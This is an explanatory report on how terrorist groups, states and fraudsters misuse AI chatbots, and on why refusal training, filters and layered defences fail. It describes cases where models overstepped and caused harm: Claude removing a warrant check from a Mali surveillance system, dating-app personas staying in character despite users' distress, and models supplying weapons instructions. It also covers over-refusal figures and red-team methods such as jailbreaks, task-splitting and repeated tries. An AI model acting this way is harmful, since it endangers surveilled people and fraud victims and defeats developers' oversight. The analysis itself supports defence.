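The most detailed evidence on an organised group comes from Juelich's research on Boko Haram, based on 57 interviews with 27 former members in north-eastern Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that, according to these former members, both of the group's main factions had set up units to put questions to AI systems and pass the answers to commanders. The units managed paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from Islamic State contacts abroad. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to send their questions up the chain of command.

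Foreign jihadists trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025. One session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters, and the trainers supplied laptops. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users looked for a way around it, asked their trainers for help or switched accounts.

Former members described benefits from AI, including more powerful explosives. One fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes made sense. The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

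AI's contribution would be hard to separate from the other changes. The foreign trainers presumably brought their own experience, and a commander who has lost 60 men may decide without AI advice to use smaller units. The advice could also be disastrous. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction took up motorcycle training on AI's advice, and that 18 fighters died in it while eight completed it.

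The interviews are stronger evidence that the group used AI and of how it did so. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University who was not involved, said the interviews supported what his own work had begun to show, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Until recently, experts relied mainly on what such groups left online, and concluded that the groups used AI mostly for propaganda and recruitment. That online material would not have revealed a unit that answers commanders' questions in a camp.

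### Weapons programmes

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, people developed weapons software, and in the other two they gathered intelligence or bought equipment.

The group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers while working on guided weapons. It ran several copies of the model at once and gave each a role. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon. The company's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests.

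A small, probably freelance team in Russia wrote software meant to let a swarm of attack drones choose targets, including people, and attack without human approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real hardware. A researcher in China built 12 versions of a program for planning strikes on air defences and, midway through, changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

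Expertise matters more in the weapons cases than in the fraud and propaganda cases in Anthropic's report, but the users supplied much of it themselves. According to Anthropic, they already knew the weapons hardware and had access to it. AI did programming for them, so they did not have to recruit programmers, pay them or trust them with a secret. It is unclear how much time this saved, because an ordinary state weapons programme can usually find programmers, while a cell in northern Yemen may not be able to.

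In the other Russian case, a procurement manager used Claude to find suppliers, draft emails that hid who the final buyer was, and plan routes around European export controls. Automated tools collected prices for about 40 items per tender. A clerk could have done all of this, and Anthropic says each request looked innocent by itself.

### Fraud and impersonation

Official figures show that fraud is growing, but it is hard to tell from them how much AI contributes. Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to internet crime in 2025, about a quarter more than in 2024, according to the FBI's annual report. About 22,000 of the complaints involved AI, with losses of about $893 million, or 4% of the total. The FBI's 2026 figures are due in spring 2027.

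The true share could be much higher than 4%, because victims often can't tell that software produced a well-written message or a call in a relative's voice, and many never report the fraud. But some complaints may involve AI only because the swindler was selling a fake AI investment. As with the terrorism tracker, AI did not necessarily cause the losses in frauds that used it, since the same criminal might have robbed the same victim with a message written without AI.

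Bengio and colleagues similarly found in February 2026 that AI's use in scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual imagery was well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are was limited.

Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had built more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but about three in four profiles were AI personas with instructions never to admit they were AI. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas chatted with at least 25,000 people, mainly in the United States, who had to pay to keep the conversation going.

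Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. At one message every 30 seconds, the studio would have needed about 175 people working eight-hour shifts every day to match that. Romance fraud is old and takes no special knowledge, but few criminals could pay and supervise so many writers.

The studio still hired gig workers to make live video calls and follow users on social media, which reassured users who had begun to suspect a bot. Another AI model suggested replies for these workers to send. Some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued in character. Anthropic's account gives the number of conversations and messages, but not how much money people lost.

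AI can also help an impostor pass as competent. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. Some could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. AI probably let these workers hold jobs they could not have held otherwise, although North Korea was already placing better-trained people in such jobs.

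Convincing copies of a particular person's face or voice are a more distinct change. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants appeared to be colleagues but were AI-generated fakes. Swindlers had long sent emails in a manager's name, which a cautious employee could check with a call, but in this case the call was also faked.

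Terrorist groups could use the same methods to raise money. CSIS expects AI to help them with forged documents, fake charities and online scams, though it notes that these groups are generally less capable than full-time criminals. Such fraud might not appear in the statistics, and if it did, it would be counted as ordinary crime.

### Sexual imagery

Faking a convincing nude picture of someone used to require skill with editing software and a lot of time. Now a person with no expertise can use an AI app to make one in seconds from an ordinary photograph. The victim may be a classmate or colleague who never shared an intimate image.

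Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised pictures of real people on a large scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group scaled up its estimate from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had published.

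The estimate for all sexualised images is statistically reliable because they made up about two thirds of a large sample. The estimate for children rests on about 100 images, so chance could make it about 20% too high or too low. Both estimates depend on how the group judged what was sexualised, and the estimate for children also depends on how it judged people's ages from their appearance. The group's definition of sexualised images included people in underwear or swimwear, so the 3 million is not a count of nudes.

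The most widely used counts of AI-generated child sexual abuse material come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to have it removed. Its analysts found 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The ratio between the two years means little because the 2024 count was so low, but the increase to thousands is real and came as video generators were improving quickly.

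The Foundation counts what its analysts find and confirm. Its figures therefore depend partly on where the analysts search, and leave out material that people keep on their own devices or share in closed groups. They also don't show how many people made the videos, since one offender with a suitable model can produce hundreds. The figures are best read as a minimum for what is in circulation.

Fully synthetic material can harm real children too. Some models were trained on images of actual abuse, and large amounts of synthetic material make police work harder, because investigators have to establish whether a child in a picture exists and needs rescuing. Other output shows identifiable children in altered versions of their ordinary photographs.

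The European Union has responded by banning AI "nudification" apps, which create fake nudes of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. The EU added it to the AI Act, its main law on AI, through an amendment that took effect in July. The ban is too recent to know how well it works.

Restricting apps that generate sexual images has a reasonable chance of reducing casual use. Many people who make such images use an app because it is easy, and would not set up a model themselves if the app disappeared. Regulators can also use app stores, advertisers and payment companies to put pressure on a business that sells to the public. A determined offender who runs a downloaded model at home is much harder to reach. This matters most for the abuse of children, where offenders already work hard to hide.

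### Propaganda and its audience

Propaganda works only if somebody produces it, gets it in front of people and changes what they believe or do. AI has made it very cheap to produce, but the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report show that getting it in front of people is still difficult.

Anthropic rated most of the operations on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to describe how far an operation has spread. Category One means the content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories, up to Six, mean wider exposure.

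| Operation | What AI helped to produce | Category | Evidence of an audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts and forged government documents | Four | Daily broadcasts on an established radio station |
| Staff and contractors producing for Russian state media | Articles and broadcast text | None given | From about 2,000 views of one post to text used on air |
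| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, false personas and posts in several languages | Three | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards shared some content |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three | Videos on several channels, but no sign of a wider audience |
| Operation directed by officials of the United Arab Emirates | Testimony for the UN, political dossiers and a fake human rights group | Three | Anthropic could not confirm broad attention or any effect on policy |
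| French advertising company | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Two | Little visible engagement |
| Turkish company targeting Malaysia | Voter profiles, false dossiers and software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | Two | No sign of spread to real communities |
| Iranian opposition movement in exile | Impersonation of an activist, and invented Iranians on video | Two | The movement's own media, with unknown engagement |
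| One person in Kenya | Political posts in batches of 50 | One | No sign that it reached real people |

The categories describe how widely an operation's content spread, not how popular or persuasive it was. The Bangladeshi operation is in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them.

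The French company shows what cheap production makes possible. Suppose a writer charges $50 an article and AI can produce one for five cents (both prices are invented). Then 8,913 articles would cost about $446,000 from the writer and about $446 from AI. At the lower price, a client could afford to have nearly every article fail. The company also wrote for different political sides, depending on who was paying, and rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different readers.

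The operations with the widest genuine reach used state media, which already had listeners and viewers. AI's contribution was letting one employee produce much more material. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic also used Claude to write staff contracts, score employees' articles for political loyalty and recommend whom to dismiss.

Other companies have reported similar findings. In *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), OpenAI rated none of the five campaigns it had disrupted above Category Two. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) found that state-backed groups mainly used its Gemini model to work faster and produce more. Both reports cover models much weaker than today's, but Anthropic's cases from 2026 fit the same pattern.

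The companies may still underestimate the reach of such operations. Anthropic catches many of them while people are preparing the material, so some failed because the company stopped them. It also cannot see how far content spreads once somebody posts it elsewhere.

An AI-generated image can reach a large audience at the right moment. On 29 July 2024, less than three hours after the murder of children in Southport, England, an X account posted an AI-generated image of men in Muslim dress with knives, next to a crying child. It drew about 900,000 views, according to CREST, a British centre for security research. Anti-immigrant riots followed in several towns. But a false name for the attacker, which needed no AI, also spread widely, so nobody can say how much the image contributed to the riots. AI's main advantage here was speed, since the image was ready while people still knew very little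 about the attack.

Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-written content can be as persuasive as content written by people. That would make AI a cheap substitute for a human propagandist, but not a more persuasive one. However, participants in an experiment are given the text to read, while on social media it competes with everything else on the screen. CSIS notes that most propaganda fails and that many people who see extremist material reject it.

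Reach is also becoming harder to measure, because a post's audience can consist of fake accounts. The Turkish company's software let users set how many artificial views a post should get, and one request was for a million views in support of Malaysia's prime minister. A high view count may impress a client even if no voter saw the post.

Some deception works with only a small audience. The Iranian opposition operation had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations in his name with his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved. The operation also compiled detailed profiles of dozens of people. It scored only Two on a scale designed for mass exposure, but even a few conversations could do serious harm because contact with the opposition can lead to arrest in Iran.

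### Surveillance with fewer people

Most propaganda fails because it doesn't find an audience, but surveillance doesn't need one. Surveillance has traditionally been limited by labour, because people have to read the messages, translate them, connect them to names and write the reports. Anthropic's cases suggest that AI is removing much of that limit.

According to Anthropic, a unit in China that gathered intelligence on religious groups once needed many teams of analysts. It is now a single office that uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist organisations, members of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) and the leaders of a Taiwanese church. The report on each person had to list scandals and other weaknesses that officials could exploit.

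Another operation, which appeared to serve Chinese state security, tried to recruit informants among people in Syria with access to Uyghur fighters. The person running it knew no Arabic. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated the replies as they came in, and played the role of an expert to check whether the deception was convincing. It also helped pick out people under financial stress or separated from their families. It refused some of the more extreme requests, such as help with covert interrogation. Anthropic does not report whether anyone agreed to become an informant.

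In Iran, two units linked to the security services used Claude to build tools for identifying people online and to analyse more than 155,000 posts, from which they selected 39 opposition accounts. One of the units belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. That total covers all of the organisation's work, so it doesn't measure what AI added.

These cases show that states are building and using such systems, but they rarely show what happened to the people in the files. A police academy student in China used Claude to name ten private citizens for "control", a category that included coercive questioning and close monitoring. It is not known whether the police acted on the list. A company that sees only the conversation with its model will seldom learn what happened afterward, and the government that ordered the work has no reason to publish the results.

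The largest system was in Mali, where one consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering for a platform covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It could record calls and messages, recognise people by voice when they changed SIM cards, and infer secret meetings. At the consultant's request, Claude removed a warrant check from the part that writes a dossier on any chosen phone number. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented how Malian security services detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but this did not shut down the platform, because the state's intelligence service runs it on its own computers with a local AI model.

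## Why models trained to refuse still help

Anthropic trains Claude to decline harmful requests, but Claude refused only some of the requests behind these surveillance operations and carried out many others. Such training makes harmful help less common, but more training examples of the same kind can only partly close the gaps it leaves.

### What the training changes

A language model writes an answer piece by piece, each time picking from the likely continuations. Refusal training adjusts the model so that a refusal becomes the most likely continuation of any request that resembles the harmful examples in its training data. The model generalises from those examples rather than from a list of forbidden facts. It can generalise too narrowly, which lets harmful requests through, or too broadly, which blocks innocent ones.

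*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* explains that refusal training only suppresses dangerous knowledge. Much of that knowledge is hard to separate from what makes the model useful. Adam Hadley, executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, says in the Combating Terrorism Center's article on guardrails that a system able to reason like a doctoral chemist will also understand explosives. When a harmful request gets past the training, the model can therefore answer it as competently as any other. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which O'Brien co-wrote, found that even a model trained without dangerous documents can use dangerous information it gets through a search tool.

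Developers also have to think of a kind of harmful request before they can collect examples of it. Some kinds, such as requests for bomb instructions, are obvious, but others become obvious only after somebody has misused a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) calls it an open question whether the usual training methods can be made reliable, and Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, tells policymakers that no available way to prevent misuse is wholly reliable.

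### A purpose nobody can verify

Developers train the same model to be helpful, and this conflicts with refusal whenever a request could come from either an honest person or a malicious one. A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose training awards 1 point for a useful answer to an honest user, deducts 10 points for helping a malicious one, and gives nothing for a refusal. If *p* is the chance that the user is malicious, the average score for answering is

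(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 10 = 1 − 11*p*

This is positive whenever *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%, so this kind of training favours answering when more than about 91% of the people who send such a request are honest.

A user who announces a harmful purpose pushes *p* close to 1, and the model should refuse. But suppose that mentioning research lowers *p* from 20% to 5%. The favoured response then changes from a refusal to an answer, even though the user is asking for the same information. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, and the model can't contact the university to check. The developer could raise the penalty from 10 points to 100, which lowers the threshold to about 1%, but the model would then refuse many more honest people.

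Real training doesn't follow such a simple formula, but its results show the same tension. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify, and slightly more willing than its predecessor to write in an extremist's voice when the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise.

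Since GPT-5, OpenAI has used an approach called safe completion, which judges the answer rather than the user's intent. Training penalises answers that break the company's rules, with heavier penalties for serious breaches, and rewards other answers according to how helpful they are. A person who asks about a dual-use subject should get a general explanation without the details needed to cause harm, whatever purpose they give. This makes lying about their purpose less useful to attackers, but honest specialists who need those details also have to do without them.

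### Harmful projects made of ordinary requests

Even a model that judged every answer correctly could help with a harmful project if each part of the project were harmless by itself. The Russian procurement manager who used Claude to get around export controls asked for supplier lists and emails, which businesses need every day. Propaganda operations also involve ordinary tasks such as editing text, sorting posts and fixing software.

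Anthropic's newest test of influence operations has 16 scenarios, each played out in ten conversations, in which a simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive aim. The graders count partial help towards a harmful result as harmful. In these tests, Mythos 5.1 helped with legitimate campaign messages but declined to write the posting schedule and false account histories that would have disguised the accounts as independent people. This is a good result, but it depended on the user revealing enough to make the aim clear.

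An outside company, Trajectory Labs, examined the same problem in hacking. Its testers spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1, with its filters running, to produce working attacks on known software flaws. They never got a complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. In ten sessions, the testers instead split the work into requests that each looked defensive or educational. They got a working attack in four of those sessions, with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps.

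Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable's help. If so, the uplift from Fable was small. The test still shows that a developer can't judge a project from only the part that passes through its own model, and attackers can use several models at once.

Long conversations are harder still, because the model has to keep to its judgement from one message to the next. A model that handles each message correctly 98% of the time will handle ten in a row correctly only about 82% of the time, if the mistakes are independent. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In child safety tests without any added instructions, the model gave harmless responses to 99.9% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations.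 The two tests use different cases and grading, so length may not explain the whole gap.

### Tech Against Terrorism's pilot

Tech Against Terrorism published the most detailed public test of how models respond to would-be terrorists, a pilot, in July 2026. The organisation tested 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The pilot covered 26 of the about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism that the organisation had listed. Each test was one written question and one answer, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal. The questions came in three versions, in which the user stated a harmful purpose, gave no particular purpose, or claimed to be a researcher.

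The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway. Overall, 32% of responses contained usable help, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). Assuming that the full refusals gave no help, roughly a quarter of the other responses were of no real use to an attacker either. This is one reason Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) warns against treating a refusal rate as a safety rating.

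Compliance rose from 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be doing research, although the requests had the same technical content. The points calculation predicts this pattern. Hadley gives a similar explanation, that training leaves a model with two objectives, which conflict when a user claims to be doing research. But the inability to verify intent can't excuse the 17%, since those users had said they wanted to cause harm.

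Refusal rates also varied widely by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. They complied with about two-thirds of requests on operational security (how to avoid detection), planning with AI agents and autonomous operations.

Hadley concludes that developers built guardrails around the questions they expected. That is probably right about improvised chemical weapons, since no developer would knowingly guard against them less than against explosives. It is less certain for operational security, because journalists, dissidents and people hiding from a violent partner ask similar questions, and a developer may have decided that models should answer them. A low refusal rate is also less worrying for knives than for bombs, since someone planning a stabbing needs little technical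 advice.

#### The comparison with web search

Sceptics object that a terrorist could find the same information with a search engine. To test this, Tech Against Terrorism had an AI agent run equivalent web searches for each request, collected what a competent person could find from public sources in a comparable time, and graded how much more the model had provided. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, it also had to consider whether the answers were accurate, because a confident but wrong answer does not help an attacker.

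Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer on such weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online. Nine gave accurate, detailed instructions that somebody could act on.

This is a better baseline than assuming that an attacker starts with nothing, but the result depends on how well the agent searched. If it missed a document that a patient person would have found, the model's answer would look more valuable than it was. Counting the models that gave at least one such answer shows how many can fail but doesn't measure how often they do. The comparison also covers only information. Most novices in Active Site's laboratory trial had usable instructions for some tasks and still did not finish, so an accurate answer may increase an attacker's knowledge much more than their chance of success.

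Hadley told DW that a determined person will eventually find most information, but argued that models make it faster and easier to get and can act as "a bomb-making coach". Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that AI may give attackers more information sooner but is unlikely by itself to make their attacks more successful. The pilot's results can't show which of them is right, because the pilot used single questions and a coach would help over weeks of conversation.

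#### How far to trust the result

Someone had deliberately removed the refusal training from two of the 27 models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, these two account for about 7 percentage points of average compliance, whatever the stated purpose. Without them, compliance would be roughly 11% for a harmful purpose and 38% for research, and the share of responses with usable help would fall from 32% to about 27% at the lowest. The two models therefore inflate the headline figure somewhat, but the effect of the stated purpose looks even larger among ordinary models.

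The other 21 open-weight models affect the average much more. The pilot gives each model equal weight, so a little-used model counts as much as OpenAI's, and the result doesn't show how often a typical user would get help. But an attacker can choose the least safe model. Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from the United Arab Emirates, ranked safest, with China's open-weight MiniMax close behind. The two stripped models and two from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. Tech Against Terrorism infers that being open or closed is not what separates the safer models from the less safe ones. That seems fair for models as their developers release them, though four closed models are too few to represent closed models in general.

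Tech Against Terrorism also calls its figures a conservative floor, because the pilot used only English and real users can ask again. This is reasonable for an attacker who keeps trying. But the average over all 150 kinds of misuse could be higher or lower than the pilot's, because the 26 kinds it covered may be easier or harder for models to handle than the rest.

The organisation has an interest in the outcome, because it wants developers to test for terrorism as a separate category before release and offers to build its own list of misuses into their tests. But other tests found similar failures. The US Government Accountability Office, which has no such service to offer, obtained attack plans from four leading closed models. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that eight of ten popular chatbots helped simulated teenagers plan attacks, according to IBTimes UK's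 *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. The share of harmful answers varies with the questions and the models, so the pilot's 32% matters less than its evidence on where refusals fail.

### What honest users lose

A developer could close the gap between 17% and 42% by having its model ignore any claim of research, but such claims are often true. Historians study terrorist manuals, moderators have to recognise recruitment material, and vaccine researchers ask how viruses spread. If 990 of every 1,000 people who give a research purpose are honest, a model that refuses them all turns away 99 honest people for each liar.

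A model should give a user's stated purpose less weight as the information requested becomes more dangerous. Hardly any researcher needs working bomb instructions from a chatbot, so refusing everyone would hinder little legitimate work and may prevent a great deal of harm. A moderator who asks why a recruitment video appeals to teenagers has a much stronger case for getting an answer, and a terrorist would gain little from it. The pilot's 25-point rise is an average over many kinds of request, so part of it may be reasonable, but no stated purpose justifies the accurate weapons instructions that nine of the models gave.

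Developers have already had problems with models refusing too much. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company changed Fable 5's safeguards in August 2026 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because so many blocks were false alarms.

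A company can also try to find out who is asking without relying on the conversation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial biomedical or security work to apply for Mythos, the less restricted version. This suits a laboratory better than a student or a freelance journalist, who may have equally honest purposes but no institution to vouch for them.

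### Refusals in the models of late 2026

Developers' own tests give much higher refusal rates than the pilot. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for single requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. It tested the models without the filters and monitoring it normally adds, so the results mostly reflect training. Results for the claude.ai app are an exception because the company also gives the model standing instructions before each conversation, including some on safety.

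| Model | Harmful requests: response did not help | Harmless requests: model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, no added instructions | 94.67% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, on claude.ai | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5, no added instructions | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Opus 5, on claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5, no added instructions | 96.67% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5, on claude.ai | 99.20% | 1.54% |

For Fable 5.1, the instructions reduced harmful responses from about one in 19 to about one in 200, but the model also refused a few more harmless requests. Businesses that build products on the model have to write such instructions themselves, and an attacker who uses the programming interface can leave them out.

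These figures don't show that models have improved since the pilot, in which Claude was already among the safest. Anthropic chose and graded its own questions. This set also contained clearly harmful requests, whereas a third of the pilot's approaches had a plausible excuse. Without instructions, Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than Fable 5, which scored 96.94%, so a newer model does not always refuse more reliably.

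Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case, it declined to give a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely. This resembles the pattern in the pilot, where content followed a warning, but it is easier to defend because many of these responses discouraged drug use and the added detail could protect someone who would inject anyway. Anthropic says it deliberately grades such answers strictly.

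OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports results for a harder test, in which the requests are jailbreak attempts. In the company's cyber evaluations, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%.

But Astra is also far more capable, and broke into the simulated AISI network when Sol could not. For an attack that only Astra can carry out, getting past its refusals one time in twelve helps an attacker more than getting past Sol's every time. A long attack needs many answers in a row, though, so getting past Astra's refusals once may not be enough unless the same jailbreak keeps working.

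According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The model's response then depends partly on evidence about the user, not only on the user's claims. However, an attacker with a new account has no history for the company to flag.

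## How well filters and layered defences hold

Refusal training lets some harmful requests through, so developers also put filters around the model. A filter's task is simpler than the model's because it only has to recognise harm, not be helpful as well. A filter can also cut off an answer that turns dangerous after an innocent-looking request. Developers can replace a filter without retraining the model, as Anthropic did in about two weeks for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

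Filters make mistakes too, so developers use them as one layer among several, an approach called defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. The layers are training, safeguards in the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to resist and recover from harm.

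### Layers that fail together

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of those requests. If they fail on exactly the same requests, the second and third layers add nothing and 10% get through.

Real layers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. All three miss the same 2% for a shared reason, such as a danger that nobody included in any layer's training examples, and their other failures are independent. Together they miss about 2.05% of harmful requests, roughly 20 times the 0.1% that three fully independent layers would miss. A fourth layer that also missed the shared 2% would only reduce the combined rate to about 2.004%.

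A developer therefore gains more from adding a layer that makes different mistakes than from adding another of the same kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found some evidence that such layers can be built. They combined an ordinary filter, which checks the conversation, with one that checks the model's internal activity and uses very little compute. The two seemed to pick up different signs of harm, and the combination did better than either alone.

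That comparison used a fixed collection of jailbreaks. A real attacker can look for the blind spot that the layers share, so layers are likely to fail together more often under attack than in such a test.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who meets a refusal can try again. If each try has a chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

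| Chance of success per try | In 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The first row matches test results reported by Bengio and colleagues, in which attackers who had ten tries at leading models still succeeded about half the time. That takes a success rate of only about 6.7% per try. The developers who ran these tests were measuring prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that somebody else's AI system reads. The results are therefore only a rough guide to how often people succeed when they misuse a model directly.

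The last row shows three independent layers that together miss 0.1% of harmful requests. An attacker who could send 1,000 such requests would probably get at least one through. If the developer closed the account after 20 failed tries, the attacker's chance would be about 2%. Limiting the number of tries can therefore do as much good as improving the filter.

Tries are rarely independent, however. If half of all attackers had a jailbreak that always worked and the other half had nothing, half would succeed on the first try and the rest would still have failed after ten. A universal jailbreak has this effect, because an attacker who has found one can expect most later requests to succeed. Testers therefore often measure how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, as well as what share of requests a system blocks.

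### What testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests and covers models released up to October of that year. The institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried to break. The answers they got with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

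But some systems took far more work to break than others. An expert got past one leading model's protections against biological misuse in only 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Another leading model, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

Two models are too few to establish a trend. Biology is also among the areas that companies protect most heavily, and the testers usually found it much easier to get harmful help on other subjects. Some filters cover only one kind of misuse, and a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to block. The test measured only whether the model complied, not whether its answers were correct or usable by a novice.

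More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the difference to the effort and money companies put into defences. This supports Stiefel's view that safeguards work where developers pay for them, but it also means that greater intelligence alone is not a reason to expect the next model to be safer.

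In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the cost of breaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold, and that two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted every attempt. However, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Both results can be true because each test covers only the attacks its testers tried.

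The UK institute's testers also found a universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. It took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

Developers now do much of this searching themselves. OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single widely used AI chip. When somebody reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, changes the safeguards and tests them again. Outside testers also help. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes how a team at the UK institute found attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, reported them and worked with the companies to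 fix them.

#### Anthropic's filters under attack

Cunningham and colleagues, who published unusually detailed results, asked testers to find a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

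Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to Anthropic's older filters, and two in 226,000 queries to a newer filter that reads each answer together with the request. The rate per query fell by about half, but the improvement is uncertain because testers found so few. If the two systems were equally strong, the newer one would do this well about one time in four. The time needed is more encouraging. Testers took an average of 27 hours for each of the four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions against the older filters, and 100 hours for the only one that did so against the newer filter.

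The final system added the filter that reads internal activity. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, and none found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model. This is a strong result, but such a jailbreak may still exist. If testers find them at a steady average rate, 1,700 hours without one is still compatible with a rate of about one every 570 hours. At that rate, ten equally skilled people working full time would need about a week and a half, on average, to find one.

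Tests of an intermediate version give another reason for caution. Testers in Anthropic's bounty programme, which pays people for finding weaknesses, also found no jailbreak that got full answers to all eight questions. But expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Honest requests that filters block

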